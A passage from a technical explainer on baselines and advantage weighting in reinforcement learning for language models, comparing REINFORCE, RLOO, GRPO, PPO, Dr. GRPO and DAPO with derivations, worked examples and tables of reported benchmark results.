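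$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

REINFORCE (Williams, 1992) gives an unbiased estimate of this average from a few sampled completions. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) applies REINFORCE to preference training by treating a whole completion as one action, because the reward model scores only complete texts.

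Now subtract a baseline $b$ from every reward. The expected update changes by $-b$ times the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, and that average is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The proof requires that the baseline $b$ not depend on the completion whose weight it adjusts, and that the completions be sampled from the current policy. Suppose a policy with a single adjustable logit gives completion A a probability of 0.8 and completion B a probability of 0.2. The gradients of their log-probabilities with respect to that logit are +0.2 and −0.8, which average to zero when weighted by the policy's probabilities. In a fixed dataset that contains A and B equally often, they average to −0.3, so subtracting a baseline would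 change the expected update.

A baseline can make the estimate less noisy. Suppose the same kind of policy gives A and B equal probability, so that the gradients are +0.5 and −0.5, and their rewards are 11 and 10. A positive update makes A more likely.

| Baseline | Update if the sample is A | Update if it is B | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5.5 | −5.0 | +0.25 | 5.25 |
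| 10.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| 30 | −9.5 | +10.0 | +0.25 | 9.75 |

Without a baseline, sampling B makes B more likely even though A is better, and only averaging over many samples corrects the error. With the average reward as the baseline, every sample moves the policy in the right direction. A badly chosen baseline increases the variance. The baseline that minimises the variance is an average of the rewards weighted by each completion's squared gradient norm, but the plain average is usually simpler to estimate.

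### Three ways to set the baseline

Ahmadian and colleagues describe the baseline that takes the least compute, a running average of all rewards so far in training. It ignores the prompt, so on an easy prompt nearly every completion scores above it. RLOO, GRPO and PPO instead estimate how well the policy does on each prompt.

RLOO, short for REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, comes from Kool and colleagues (2019). It samples a group of $G$ completions for the same prompt and gives each one the average reward of the others as its baseline:

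$$w_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

The other completions are independent of completion $i$, so the proof above applies and the expected gradient stays the same.

GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, subtracts the average of the whole group, including the completion itself, and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$w_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_j (r_j - \bar r)^2}$$

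Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the value model, to predict the average reward the policy will go on to get. In the simplest version of its estimate, the weight is the reward minus this prediction, which can change from token to token. The value model requires substantial computing resources. Ahmadian and colleagues count up to four models in memory at once under PPO: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) also lists the value model's resource demands as a drawback for reasoning tasks. RLOO and GRPO don't need a value model, but they have to generate several completions for every prompt.

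Suppose the policy writes four answers to the student with the late assignment, and a reward model scores them 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. For the first answer, RLOO's baseline is $(0.6 + 0.3 - 0.2)/3 = 0.23$, which gives a weight of 0.77. The group mean is 0.425 and the standard deviation is 0.438, so GRPO's weight is $0.575/0.438 = 1.31$. For PPO, suppose the value model predicts 0.40 at the start of the answer.

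| Answer | Reward | PPO, first token | RLOO | Reward minus group mean | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation | 1.0 | +0.60 | +0.77 | +0.575 | +1.31 |
| Short apology | 0.6 | +0.20 | +0.23 | +0.175 | +0.40 |
| Vague excuse | 0.3 | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.125 | −0.29 |
| Lie | −0.2 | −0.60 | −0.83 | −0.625 | −1.43 |

Plain REINFORCE would use the rewards themselves and push up three of the four answers, including the vague excuse.

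The RLOO weights are exactly 4/3 of those in the column beside them. The group mean contains the completion's own reward, which seems to break the condition on baselines, but the effect is harmless. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the short proof. If $b_i$ is RLOO's baseline, then $\bar r = \big(r_i + (G-1)b_i\big)/G$, and therefore

$$r_i - \bar r = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i - b_i)$$

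The factor is the same for every completion, so a small change in the learning rate makes up for it. The main difference between RLOO and GRPO is that GRPO divides by $\sigma$.

Implementations vary. *MR-IQA-2* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model to rate image quality, divides by the sample standard deviation, which uses $G-1$ in place of $G$. In the example, this is 0.506, which would shrink all of GRPO's weights by 13%. Ahmadian and colleagues subtract the penalty for drift from each completion's reward before computing the baseline, whereas GRPO adds the penalty to the loss as a separate term.

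When PPO and GRPO take several steps on the same completions, they weight each token by its advantage times the ratio of its current probability to its probability when it was sampled. Once that ratio has moved more than a set amount, typically 20%, in the direction the advantage favours, the token's weight becomes zero. On the first step every ratio is 1, so the weights equal the advantages.

### Praise and blame balance over the group

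RLOO's four weights add up to zero, with +1.0 in total for the two better answers and −1.0 for the two worse ones. GRPO's weights also add up to zero before rounding. This is true of any weights based on a group mean, because deviations from a mean cancel. DPO balances the weights within each pair, but RLOO and GRPO balance them only over the whole group, so the lie can receive most of the negative weight. The PPO weights add up to +0.10 because the value model's prediction was slightly too low.

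Weights measured from the group mean sum to zero, so each one depends on how a completion compares with the others in its group. An earlier example used a baseline of 1.0 to push down two completions that both advised lying. A group mean can push both down only if the group also contains a better completion. If four completions that advise lying have rewards of −0.5, −0.7, −1.2 and −1.5, the mean is −0.975 and the two least bad ones get positive weights. A value model could push down all four if it had learned that the policy usually answers this prompt well.

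Subtracting the group mean also cancels the arbitrary constant that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves in a reward model's scores for each prompt. If the four answers' rewards all rise by 5, the mean rises by 5 and none of the weights change. If the baseline were instead a running average of about 0.4 over all prompts, the same shift would give even the lie a weight of +4.4, and training would make it more likely.

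GRPO's division by $\sigma$ also removes the scale of the rewards. Four answers with rewards of 0.510, 0.506, 0.503 and 0.498 get the same GRPO weights as the four in the table, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that many implementations add to $\sigma$. But the scale matters under the Bradley-Terry model, where a gap of 1.2 between the best and worst answers means that a judge would pick the better one about 77% of the time, while a gap of 0.012 is nearly a coin toss. With a reward model, GRPO can therefore give full-sized weights to differences that are only noise. RLOO would make the second group's weights a hundred times smaller than the first group's.

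### Weights for pass or fail

With verifiable rewards, every completion scores 1 or 0. If $k$ of $G$ completions succeed, the group's success rate is $\hat p = k/G$, its mean is $\hat p$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$. GRPO's weights become

$$w_{\text{success}} = \frac{1-\hat p}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\hat p}{\hat p}}, \qquad w_{\text{failure}} = -\sqrt{\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}}$$

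One success in eight gets $\sqrt 7$, or about +2.65, and each of the seven failures gets −0.38.

| Successes out of 8 | GRPO, each success / failure | GRPO, total praise | RLOO, each success / failure | RLOO, total praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | 2.65 | +1.00 / −0.14 | 1.00 |
| 2 | +1.73 / −0.58 | 3.46 | +0.86 / −0.29 | 1.71 |
| 4 | +1.00 / −1.00 | 4.00 | +0.57 / −0.57 | 2.29 |
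| 7 | +0.38 / −2.65 | 2.65 | +0.14 / −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under both methods, the rarer outcome gets the larger weight. Within a group, the ratio of a success's weight to a failure's is also the same under both methods, so dividing by $\sigma$ changes only how much the group counts relative to other groups.

Bay and Yearick express this as an identity. Let $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ be the average gradients of the log-probability over the successes and over the failures. The average update from one group is then

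$$\sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-) \ \text{under GRPO}, \qquad \sigma^2\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-) \ \text{without the division}$$

A group with one success in eight has a $\sigma$ of 0.33, and an evenly split group has a $\sigma$ of 0.5. The uneven group counts for 66% as much as the even one under GRPO, and 44% as much without the division by $\sigma$. An evenly split group has the largest multiplier in both cases.

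### What the division by the standard deviation optimises

Let $p$ be the policy's true success rate on a prompt. Without the division, the expected update is $\frac{G-1}{G}\nabla_\theta p$, as *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) derives, so training raises the average success rate. In a very large group, $\sigma$ approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and dividing by it turns the expected update into

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\, \big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big)$$

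GRPO therefore maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead of the average of $p$. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) established this interpretation in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, and *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) also finds that GRPO's objective is close to the arcsine.

Both objectives are highest when the policy solves every prompt, but they weight intermediate improvements differently. Raising a success rate from 0.45 to 0.55 adds 0.20 to the arcsine objective, while raising it from 0.01 to 0.11 or from 0.89 to 0.99 adds 0.48. If a model cannot improve on every prompt at once, GRPO favors progress on very hard or very easy prompts, even when that means a smaller gain on medium ones.

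Groups are small in practice, which weakens this effect. Bay and Yearick calculate that with a group of 8, a prompt that the policy solves 5% of the time gets only 54% of the update that the arcsine formula predicts, because most such groups contain no success. A prompt that it solves half the time gets 93%. These corrections reduce the harder prompt's weight from 4.6 to about 2.5 and the easier one's from 2 to about 1.9. Reaching 95% of the formula's value would take a group of 69 for the harder prompt and 11 for the easier one.

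The same correction appears in real data. Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, each with the success rate of Llama 3.1 8B over 64 attempts. Under the large-group formula, 24.7% of GRPO's total update goes to problems with success rates below 10% or above 90%, compared with 13.9% without the division. When they simulated training with groups of 8 on 6,000 prompts with difficulties from the same collection, the shares were 17.0% with the division and 14.3% without it.

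### Removing the divisions

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls the effect of $\sigma$ a question-level difficulty bias. It proposes Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which does not divide by $\sigma$. The advantage is then the reward minus the group mean, which equals RLOO's advantage up to a constant factor. Wang and colleagues list two other methods, GPG and AAPO, that also omit this division.

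A developer who cares about the average success rate should remove this emphasis, while one who wants to raise success on hard prompts might keep it. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the hardest quarter of prompts reached a success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. But the simulation used a separate logit for each prompt instead of a language model, so progress on one prompt could not help or harm another. Since $\sigma$ is at most 0.5 for pass/fail rewards, GRPO's steps are also at least twice as large as Dr. GRPO's at the same learning rate, which could explain part of the gap.

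Dr. GRPO also removes the division by completion length. GRPO's loss averages over the tokens of each completion, so each token's weight is the completion's advantage divided by the number of tokens in it. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token has a weight of −0.01 in a 100-token answer and −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Liu and colleagues argue that this encourages long wrong answers and short correct ones. They suggest that the bias accounts for some of the growth in completion length that other researchers had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. They found the same division in several popular implementations of PPO, although PPO's own formula does not contain it.

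Without the division by length, the positive and negative weights balance across completions but not across tokens. Suppose four correct answers have 500 tokens each and four wrong ones have 1,500. Every token has a weight of the same size, positive in correct answers and negative in wrong ones, so the total negative weight is three times the total positive weight. DPO has a similar imbalance when a long dispreferred completion is paired with a short preferred one.

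Liu and colleagues report that Dr. GRPO stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer without reducing accuracy. They used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which solved 43.3% of the problems in the AIME 2024 mathematics competition after 27 hours of training on eight A100 processors.

Other tests suggest that removing the divisions does little to improve accuracy. In *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models on about 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, using groups of 16 completions, and averaged each model's accuracy over eight mathematics benchmarks.

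| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.02 | 38.90 |
| PPO | 34.04 | 41.59 |
| Dr. GRPO | 34.23 | 42.51 |
| GRPO | 34.24 | 42.80 |
| RLOO | 34.75 | 43.05 |

RLOO and Dr. GRPO compute the same advantages up to a factor of 16/15, yet their scores differ by about half a point. A difference of that size between any of the other methods is therefore weak evidence that one method's advantages are better than another's.

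### Groups without contrast

If all the completions in a group succeed, or all fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Bay and Yearick call such a group silent. For independent samples, its probability is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With groups of 8, this is under 1% for a prompt that the policy solves half the time and 66% for one that it solves 5% of the time. On Big-Math, the average share of silent groups falls slowly as groups grow:

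| Group size | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent groups | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

Bay and Yearick treat 11.2% of the problems as giving no training signal at any group size, because Llama solved them in all 64 attempts or in none. That is probably too pessimistic. A prompt with a true success rate of 1% has a 53% chance of producing no success in 64 attempts, so some of these problems would eventually produce a group with both successes and failures.

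When all of a prompt's completions receive the same reward, their advantages are zero and the prompt doesn't contribute to that training step. This affects hard prompts more than the division by $\sigma$ does. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) recorded both effects during training with groups of 8. In groups with mixed rewards, the factor $1/\sigma$ averaged 2.84 for one class of hard prompts, 17% higher than the 2.43 for easy prompts. But each of those hard prompts contributed to only 2.14 training steps per run on average, compared with 5.26 for each easy prompt.

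*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a widely used remedy called dynamic sampling. The system discards every silent group and samples more prompts until the batch is full of mixed groups. Refilling the batch keeps the number of useful prompts constant as the policy masters more prompts, which prevents the update from becoming smaller and noisier. Discarding alone would have little effect, since silent groups add nothing to the update.

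DAPO added its changes to GRPO one at a time on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts. Plain GRPO reached 30%. A looser upper limit on the probability ratio, equal weights for all tokens, and two changes to the handling of overlong answers raised accuracy to 42%. Dynamic sampling, added last, raised it to 50%, the largest single gain. Each change was tested only on top of the earlier ones, so dynamic sampling might help less on its own.

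The extra computation that dynamic sampling requires depends on how often all the completions in a group receive the same reward. Li and colleagues found this in 3,282 of 20,832 groups (15.75%) over three passes through their image-quality data. Dynamic sampling removed all of these groups but required 1.87 times as many sampled completions, and the time per pass rose about 40%, from 0.81 to 1.13 hours. If replacement groups had been as likely as the original ones to have differing rewards, 1.19 times as many completions would have been enough. Sampling replacements in whole batches and discarding the surplus may explain the difference.

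In return, the correlation between the model's ratings and human ratings rose by 0.006 on average over six datasets. Li and colleagues chose GRPO for their final system because they could not spare the extra time. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, where many more groups gave no training signal, dynamic sampling needed 3.5 times as many samples but learned fastest. *DAPO* argues that dynamic sampling can add little time, because the longest answers in a batch often determine how long generation takes.

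Two comparisons found no benefit from replacing silent groups. In *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 71.2 with plain GRPO and 70.6 with replacement. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling with groups of 8 improved the training objective but not the accuracy. Its explanation is an example where filtering removes the correct completions and leaves worse ones to compare. That cannot happen under DAPO's published rule, which keeps or discards whole groups. The higher objective is less surprising, since removing groups that contribute zero raises the average.

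*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that a fixed group size makes DAPO repeatedly discard hard prompts, which biases training towards prompts of medium difficulty. Plain GRPO has the same bias, because groups whose completions all get the same reward contribute nothing there either, so dynamic sampling leaves the bias in place rather than causing it. Reinforce-Ada varies the number of samples per prompt so that a hard prompt gets more chances to produce a success.

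Dynamic sampling also has to generate a group before it can detect that the group is silent. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) predicts each prompt's success rate beforehand and keeps the prompts whose rates fall in the middle range. *Where Groups Split* (2026) predicts which prompts will give mixed groups, and reports improvements over GRPO with evenly chosen prompts for models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. *QuasiMoTTo* (2026) spreads the samples for a prompt more evenly over the policy's possible answers, which produced fewer silent groups throughout training. However, its samples are not independent, so the proof that RLOO's baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged does not cover them.

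Another approach is to give nonzero weights to groups whose completions all receive the same reward. *EP-GRPO* (2026) cites RL-ZVP, which builds nonzero advantages for these groups from the policy's uncertainty at each token. This makes some use of the samples, but it bases their weights on something other than a difference in reward.

### When a lucky guess gets the largest weight

Under GRPO, the only success in a group of 16 completions gets a weight of $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.87, while each success in an evenly split group gets a weight of 1. The large weight makes sense if the rare success contains good reasoning that is also rare. If the model guessed, the large weight is what Wang, Basu and colleagues call a spurious advantage.

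They identify three settings where it can occur. In multiple-choice tasks with four options, a model that guesses every time gets 4 of 16 right on average. In datasets that seem open-ended, many answers are small integers or other short forms. A search agent rewarded only for its final answer can reach the right one through redundant or useless searches.

The second setting is harder to judge. Wang, Basu and colleagues classify 55.95% of the MATH training problems as having a limited set of possible answers. But the set often has a hundred or more members, and by their estimates a random guess from the right set would solve only about 1.5% of all the problems. The ten most common answers cover 20.6% of the problems, so a single random pick from those ten would be right only about 2% of the time, not 20.6% as they write. Sixteen such picks would include at least one success on about 17% of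 the problems, and a success that was the only one among the 16 would get the weight of 3.87.

Their own model of guessing shows why the problem may be smaller than these weights suggest. In it, the policy finds the answer by reasoning with probability $p_r$ and otherwise guesses, with a chance $p_g$ of being right:

$$p = p_r + (1 - p_r)\,p_g$$

Suppose $p_r$ is 0.1 and $p_g$ is 0.25. The success rate is then 0.325, and guessing produces 69% of the successes. But most guesses fail and get negative weights. Measured against the mean, a guess has an average advantage of $0.25 - 0.325 = -0.075$, and a reasoned answer has one of +0.675. Dividing by $\sigma$ does not change these signs. The weights in a group add up to zero, and reasoned answers never get negative weights in this model, so the average weight of a guess cannot be positive. Lucky guesses make the updates noisier, but on average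 training discourages guessing as long as the policy sometimes reasons its way to the answer. If it never does, the updates cannot favour reasoning.

Wang, Basu and colleagues propose SignBalance, which gives every success in a mixed group a fixed weight $c$ and every failure $-c\,n_+/n_-$, where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of successes and failures. Only the weight on successes is independent of the group's composition, although they describe the size of both weights that way. With $c = 1$, a lone success in a group of 16 gets 1, compared with 3.87 under GRPO, and a lone failure gets −15, compared with −3.87.

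SignBalance in fact keeps GRPO's ratio between the two weights in each group and changes only how much the group counts. In large groups, its expected update is proportional to

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{1-p} = \nabla_\theta\big(-\log(1-p)\big)$$

For success rates of 5%, 50% and 95%, this gives weights of about 1, 2 and 20, compared with GRPO's 4.6, 2 and 4.6. The method therefore also shifts training strongly towards prompts that the policy has almost mastered. That shift could explain a change in results even if guessing played no part.

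On the 0.5-billion-parameter model, SignBalance averaged 36.61 over eight benchmarks, against GRPO's 34.24. It gained most on benchmarks with limited answer sets, including 6.3 points on SAT-Math and 5.9 on AQuA, while accuracy on the open-ended MATH-500 fell from 56.6 to 53.6. The reported SAT-Math scores are all multiples of 1/64, so the gain there may be four more correct answers. At 3 billion parameters, the lead over GRPO shrank to about one point. DAPO, which computes advantages exactly as GRPO does, scored 36.27 on the smaller model, so a similar gain was possible without changing the weights that Wang, Basu and colleagues blame.

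## When advantage methods and pairwise methods give the same update

When a group contains only two completions, RLOO and GRPO weight them the way DPO does, with equal size and opposite signs. RLOO's baseline for each completion is then the other completion's reward, so the weights are

$$w_1 = r_1 - r_2, \qquad w_2 = r_2 - r_1$$

Under GRPO, each reward lies half the gap away from the group mean, and the standard deviation is also half the gap. Dividing one by the other gives +1 and −1, whatever the size of the gap. DPO uses $\pm\beta\sigma(-m)$, which depends on the policy's current margin and not on any reward. The table uses $\beta = 0.1$.

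| Reward gap | DPO margin | RLOO | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | ±1.2 | ±1 | ±0.050 |
| 1.2 | 2.2 | ±1.2 | ±1 | ±0.010 |
| 0.4 | 0 | ±0.4 | ±1 | ±0.050 |
| 0.01 | 0 | ±0.01 | ±1 | ±0.050 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ±0.050 if a judge still names a winner |

For one small step on one pair, these differences change only how far the model moves. In a batch, they also determine how much each pair contributes to the update. RLOO gives more weight to pairs with large reward gaps, DPO gives more weight to pairs that the policy separates badly, and GRPO weights all pairs equally as long as their two rewards differ.

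The updates also shrink for different reasons as the policy improves. DPO on a fixed dataset reuses the same pairs on every pass, and their weights decrease. With pass/fail rewards, the RLOO and GRPO weights stay at ±1, but fewer pairs contain one success and one failure. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, the share of such pairs is $2p(1-p)$, which is 50% at $p = 0.5$ and 9.5% at $p = 0.95$.

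The two updates match exactly only under some conditions. GRPO's original loss divides by completion length, so each token gets a weight of +0.01 in a successful 100-token completion and −0.005 in a failed 200-token one, as it would under SimPO. After the first step on a batch, GRPO also multiplies each token's weight by its probability ratio, and clipping can remove a token of the successful completion from the update while the failed completion's tokens still count.

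### Successes against failures

GRPO's average update has a similar structure for larger groups of pass/fail completions. By Bay and Yearick's identity, it is $\sigma$ times the difference between the average success gradient and the average failure gradient. If two of eight completions succeed, for example, $\sigma$ is 0.433, so the update is 0.433 times that difference. In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) derive the same form for GRPO's full loss and conclude that GRPO is a form of contrastive learning, which trains a model by contrasting good examples with bad ones. On this view, GRPO and DPO do the same thing with different numbers of good and bad examples.

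The contrast between averages is also a sum over pairs. *When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) writes GRPO as a comparison of every success with every failure, giving all pairs in a group the same weight. In the example there are 12 pairs, each with a weight of $0.433/12$, or about 0.036. At the start of training every margin is zero, so DPO run on the same 12 pairs would also weight them equally. Its update for this group would match GRPO's up to a constant, leaving aside the division by length. Later in training, DPO's weights would differ from pair to pair, while GRPO would still weight all pairs in the group equally.

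The same rewriting works for graded rewards, such as a reward model's scores. Each RLOO weight is an average of reward gaps. Writing $g_i$ for the gradient of completion $i$'s log-probability, the whole update becomes

$$\sum_i w_i\, g_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{i<j}(r_i - r_j)(g_i - g_j)$$

RLOO's update for a group of any size is therefore the sum of the two-completion updates for all pairs in the group, divided by $G-1$. GRPO's update is the same sum divided by $G\sigma$.

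Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compare GRPO and DPO in a theorem in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*. For pass/fail rewards and no clipping, both methods' updates consist of differences between a success gradient and a failure gradient, multiplied by positive weights. Truong and colleagues conclude that DPO keeps GRPO's optimisation direction with fewer computing resources.

The theorem does not support that conclusion for a whole batch, because weighting the groups differently can change the direction of their sum, even when every weight is positive. Suppose a batch has two groups of eight completions, the first with one success and the second with four. The first group's contrast would raise a shared parameter by 1.2, and the second group's would lower it by 1. GRPO weights the groups by 0.33 and 0.5, so the parameter falls by 0.10. DPO, averaged over each group's pairs at the start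 of training, weights both groups by 0.05, so the parameter rises by 0.01.

Truong and colleagues also found a difference when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with search and other tools. With plain DPO on whole attempts, the model scored 61.6% on the question-answering benchmark Bamboogle and 30.0% on AIME 2024. With Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for tasks with several turns, it scored 69.6% and 40.0%, and it also did better on the two other benchmarks in that comparison. Differences in tuning could account for part of this, but the two methods were not interchangeable even though they share a pairwise form.

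### The control-variate argument

The usual explanation for GRPO's success is that the group mean is a good baseline, and that a larger group estimates it more accurately. Wu and colleagues offer another explanation, based on control variates. A control variate is a quantity that fluctuates together with the one being estimated, so that subtracting it cancels some of the noise. They treat the failure gradient as a control variate for the success gradient:

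$$\mathrm{Var}(g_+ - c\,g_-) = \mathrm{Var}(g_+) + c^2\,\mathrm{Var}(g_-) - 2c\,\mathrm{Cov}(g_+, g_-)$$

If the two gradients have a correlation of $\rho$, the best choice of $c$ reduces the variance to $(1-\rho^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(g_+)$. A correlation of 0.8 would leave 36% of the original variance.

The baseline determines $c$. With two successes in eight, a baseline of 0 gives $c = 0$, so the failures have no effect, and a baseline of 0.5 gives $c = 3$. The group mean, here 0.25, always gives $c = 1$, which is not generally the best value. If the two gradients have equal variance and correlation $\rho$, raising $c$ from 0 to 1 multiplies the variance by $2(1-\rho)$, which lowers it only when $\rho$ exceeds 0.5.

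Wu and colleagues expect a positive correlation because the same model writes both completions for the same prompt. This reasoning has a gap. The completions in a group are independent samples, so for a given prompt, knowing which success the policy wrote does not help predict which failure it wrote. The covariance is then zero. The average gradients even point in opposite directions, because the policy's overall average gradient is zero:

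$$p\,\mathbb{E}[g_+] + (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[g_-] = 0$$

In the earlier policy with one adjustable logit and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the two gradients were +0.2 and −0.8.

Subtracting the failure gradient still helps because it provides another sample with information about the same direction. The failure gradient points the opposite way from the success gradient on average, so subtracting it makes the expected update larger without changing its direction. At a success rate of 0.5, the expected update doubles, while the standard deviation grows by a factor of only about 1.4 if the two gradients are equally noisy. After dividing by completion length, the average gradient is no longer zero, so the correlation between the two gradients could be positive in practice, but a shared prompt is not enough to show that it is.

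Small groups can be justified without the control variate. In a group of two with pass/fail rewards, a success gets a weight of +1 if its partner fails and 0 if its partner succeeds. Averaged over many pairs, a success gets $1-p$ and a failure gets $-p$, where $p is the probability of success$. A perfect baseline would give the same advantages. Each pair gives a very crude estimate of the baseline, but the errors average out over training.

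With groups of two, GRPO and RLOO give identical weights in this case because the reward gap is either 1 or 0. GRPO then raises the average success rate, as RLOO does, and loses its usual emphasis on very hard and very easy prompts. GRPO runs with groups of two and groups of sixteen therefore differ in this emphasis as well as in the amount of noise.

### Groups of two against groups of sixteen

Wu and colleagues compared the smallest version, which they call 2-GRPO, with 16-GRPO on three models. They trained on about 7,500 problems from MATH and, for two of the models, also on 7,500 problems from DAPO's training set. Every run made ten passes over the problems, so each 2-GRPO run generated about 150,000 completions and each 16-GRPO run about 1.2 million.

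Both methods used 512 completions in each update to keep the noise per update similar. 2-GRPO used 256 prompts with two completions each, and the other method used 32 prompts with sixteen each. 2-GRPO therefore made one eighth as many updates, and Wu and colleagues raised its learning rate eightfold to compensate. The table shows single-attempt accuracy averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

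| Model and training set | Before | Groups of 2 | Groups of 16 | Hours (2 / 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 18.1 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 2.1 / 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 21.3 | 40.4 | 39.9 | 2.4 / 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH | 33.3 | 42.2 | 43.8 | 7.1 / 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DAPO subset | 18.1 | 33.9 | 35.9 | 2.1 / 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO subset | 21.3 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 3.6 / 17.7 |

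Wu and colleagues report that groups of two reached 98.1% of the performance of groups of sixteen, with 12.5% of the completions and 21% of the training time. The figure is 97.4% for single-attempt accuracy and 99.9% for the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts. Both of these percentages include accuracy that the models had before training. Counting only the improvement in single-attempt accuracy, groups of two still achieved about 94% of the gain from groups of sixteen.

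Training curves showed that 2-GRPO was also faster on a geometry task with images and on code generation. In a longer run on MATH, Wu and colleagues replaced pairs whose completions received equal rewards, as DAPO does. With this change, 2-GRPO reached higher test scores than 16-GRPO in less time.

Another experiment used groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16 without GRPO's division by $\sigma$. Omitting this division removes the difference in emphasis between prompts. The curves followed similar trends, but the reward during training rose with the total number of completions. Larger groups helped when the number of passes stayed fixed.

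### Hard prompts

The main worry about pairs is that they rarely contain a success on a hard prompt. For a prompt that the policy solves 10% of the time, the probability that a group is informative, with at least one success and one failure, is

$$2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18 \quad\text{for a pair}, \qquad 1 - 0.9^{16} - 0.1^{16} \approx 0.81 \quad\text{for a group of 16}$$

But the group of sixteen costs eight times as much. Sixteen completions divided into eight pairs produce 1.44 informative pairs on average.

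| Success rate | Pair is informative | Group of 16 is informative | Informative pairs per 16 completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | over 99.9% | 4.00 |
| 0.1 | 18% | 81% | 1.44 |
| 0.01 | 2.0% | 15% | 0.16 |

Few successes are therefore wasted when the same number of completions is split into pairs. At a success rate of 0.1, sixteen completions contain 1.6 successes on average, and 90% of those are paired with a failure. The chance that at least one of the eight pairs has one success and one failure is 80%, almost the same as the chance that a single group of sixteen contains both. Wu and colleagues prove a related result. If the success rate never falls below its starting value, spreading the same number of attempts over successive updates gives at least as good a chance of finding a success as making them all in one update.

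Pairs use fewer failures per success than large groups do. A lone success in a group of sixteen is compared with the average of fifteen failures, while a success in a pair is compared with only one. If all the gradients are independent and equally noisy, the variance of the contrast is $1 + 1/15$, or about 1.07, times that of a single gradient in the large group, and 2 times in the pair. More prompts per batch can offset this, but at a success rate of 0.1, about 82% of pairs contribute nothing because both completions succeed or both fail.

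The proof assumes equal numbers of completions, but 2-GRPO used fewer in the main experiment. Over ten passes, a prompt with a constant success rate of 0.1 would give 2-GRPO two successes on average and 16-GRPO sixteen. At a success rate of 0.01, the chance of at least one informative group in ten passes would be 18% with pairs and 80% with groups of sixteen. 2-GRPO did well despite this, perhaps because problems of medium difficulty provided most of the useful updates. The result is weaker evidence about training sets of mostly very hard problems.

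### Evidence for larger groups

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) found a clearer advantage for larger groups when they varied group size in *F-GRPO*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems, and measured accuracy in one attempt and the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

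| Group size | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.9 | 70.5 |
| 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 |
| 4 | 36.4 | 71.1 |
| 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| 16 | 38.4 | 67.5 |
| 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 |

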